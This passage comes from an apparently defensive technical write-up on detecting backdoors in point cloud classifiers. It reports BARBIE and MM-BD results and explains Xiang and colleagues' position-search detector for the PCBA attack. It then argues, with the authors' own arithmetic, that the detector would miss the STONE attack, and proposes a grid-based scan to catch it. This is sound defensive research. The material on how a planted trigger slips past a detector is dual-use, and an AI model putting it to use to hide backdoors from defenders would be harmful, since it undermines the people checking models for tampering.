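Two further detectors test the whole model. BARBIE measures how separable the classes are in the model's internal features and counts violations of the expected range. The backdoored models had two, three and four violations as the poisoning rate rose, all below the limit of five. The team had only a few clean models to set up this test. MM-BD checks whether the model can favour one class by an unusually large margin. It flags a model if the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme in a clean model, is below 0.05.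 The values were 0.075, 0.120 and 0.129, so MM-BD classified all three models as clean. Without results for clean models trained in the same way, it is hard to tell whether four violations or a p-value of 0.075 would be unusual.

### Why point clouds need a different search

The Neural Cleanse mask covers pixels, so a defender can't apply it to a point cloud, where an inserted trigger could be anywhere in space. Methods that detect poisoned samples from their internal features also had difficulty with PCBA, Xiang's attack, which inserts a cluster of points. In a PointNet with this backdoor, the features of poisoned clouds overlapped with those of clean clouds from the target class.

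*Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) adapted the search to look for a position instead of a pattern. PCBA depends mostly on where the cluster is, so the defender inserts a single point and moves it. For each source class, the defender looks for the position closest to its objects where the point makes the model misclassify at least 90% of them. The most common wrong label becomes the suspected target. This takes one search per class rather than one per pair of classes.

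Some clean models also have such positions, usually between similar classes. Xiang and colleagues call these "intrinsic backdoors" and use a combined statistic to distinguish them from planted ones:

r = w × rₜ / rₛ

Here rₛ is the average distance from the position to objects of the source class, and rₜ is the same average for the suspected target class. An attacker's position should be close to the source objects, whereas an intrinsic one tends to be close to the target objects too. The factor w, scaled between 0 and 1, measures whether separate searches on individual clouds lead towards the same position. They should if the attacker planted one trigger, but intrinsic positions vary from object to object.

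The defender then tests whether the largest r is unusual compared with the others. A real backdoor may affect several source classes, so the comparison leaves out every class with the same suspected target as the class with the largest r.

With ten clean clouds per class, the detector found the PCBA backdoor in eight of nine ModelNet40 classifiers (seven PointNets, one PointNet++ and one DGCNN) and identified the correct target each time. It narrowly missed the ninth, with a p-value of 0.054 against a threshold of 0.05, and raised no false alarms on nine clean models. This is a good result for a defender who has no training data, but every attack had one source class and one target.

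### Applying the search to STONE

We think this detector would miss STONE in its published form because STONE's spheres are near the edges of the cube, far from most objects of every class. If every object were a ball that just fits inside the cube, a sphere centred at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) would be 0.28 from both source and target objects (our arithmetic). The ratio rₜ/rₛ would then be 1, which is not suspicious.

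The comparison between source classes would also fail, because STONE's triggers work on inputs of any class. If the 40 source classes pointed to the four targets equally often, the detector would leave out ten classes and compare the largest r with 30 other r values that the backdoor also affects (our arithmetic). With a universal attack that has one target, the detector would also have trouble, because it would leave out nearly every class and have almost nothing to compare.

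Searching by position might work better. A defender could insert a small sphere at each of 343 positions on a grid with a spacing of 0.15, so that every possible centre between 0.05 and 0.95 is within 0.13 of a tested one. Testing ten clean clouds from each of 40 classes at every position would take 137,200 predictions (our arithmetic), which is modest for these small networks. In a clean model, we expect most objects to keep their label or change to the labels of various similar classes. In a model with STONE's backdoor, objects of nearly all classes should change to the same label when the sphere is near one trigger position, and to another label when it is near the next.

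Like the ET statistic, this test wouldn't need most classes to be clean. It should also work against dual spheres if one sphere of a pair is enough to identify the target. The defender could then continue training the model on clean clouds with spheres added at the suspicious positions, keeping the correct labels, as in Neural Cleanse's unlearning. The scan would have to use the same scaling as the victim's model, and it would miss triggers that don't insert points, such as rotations and deformations.
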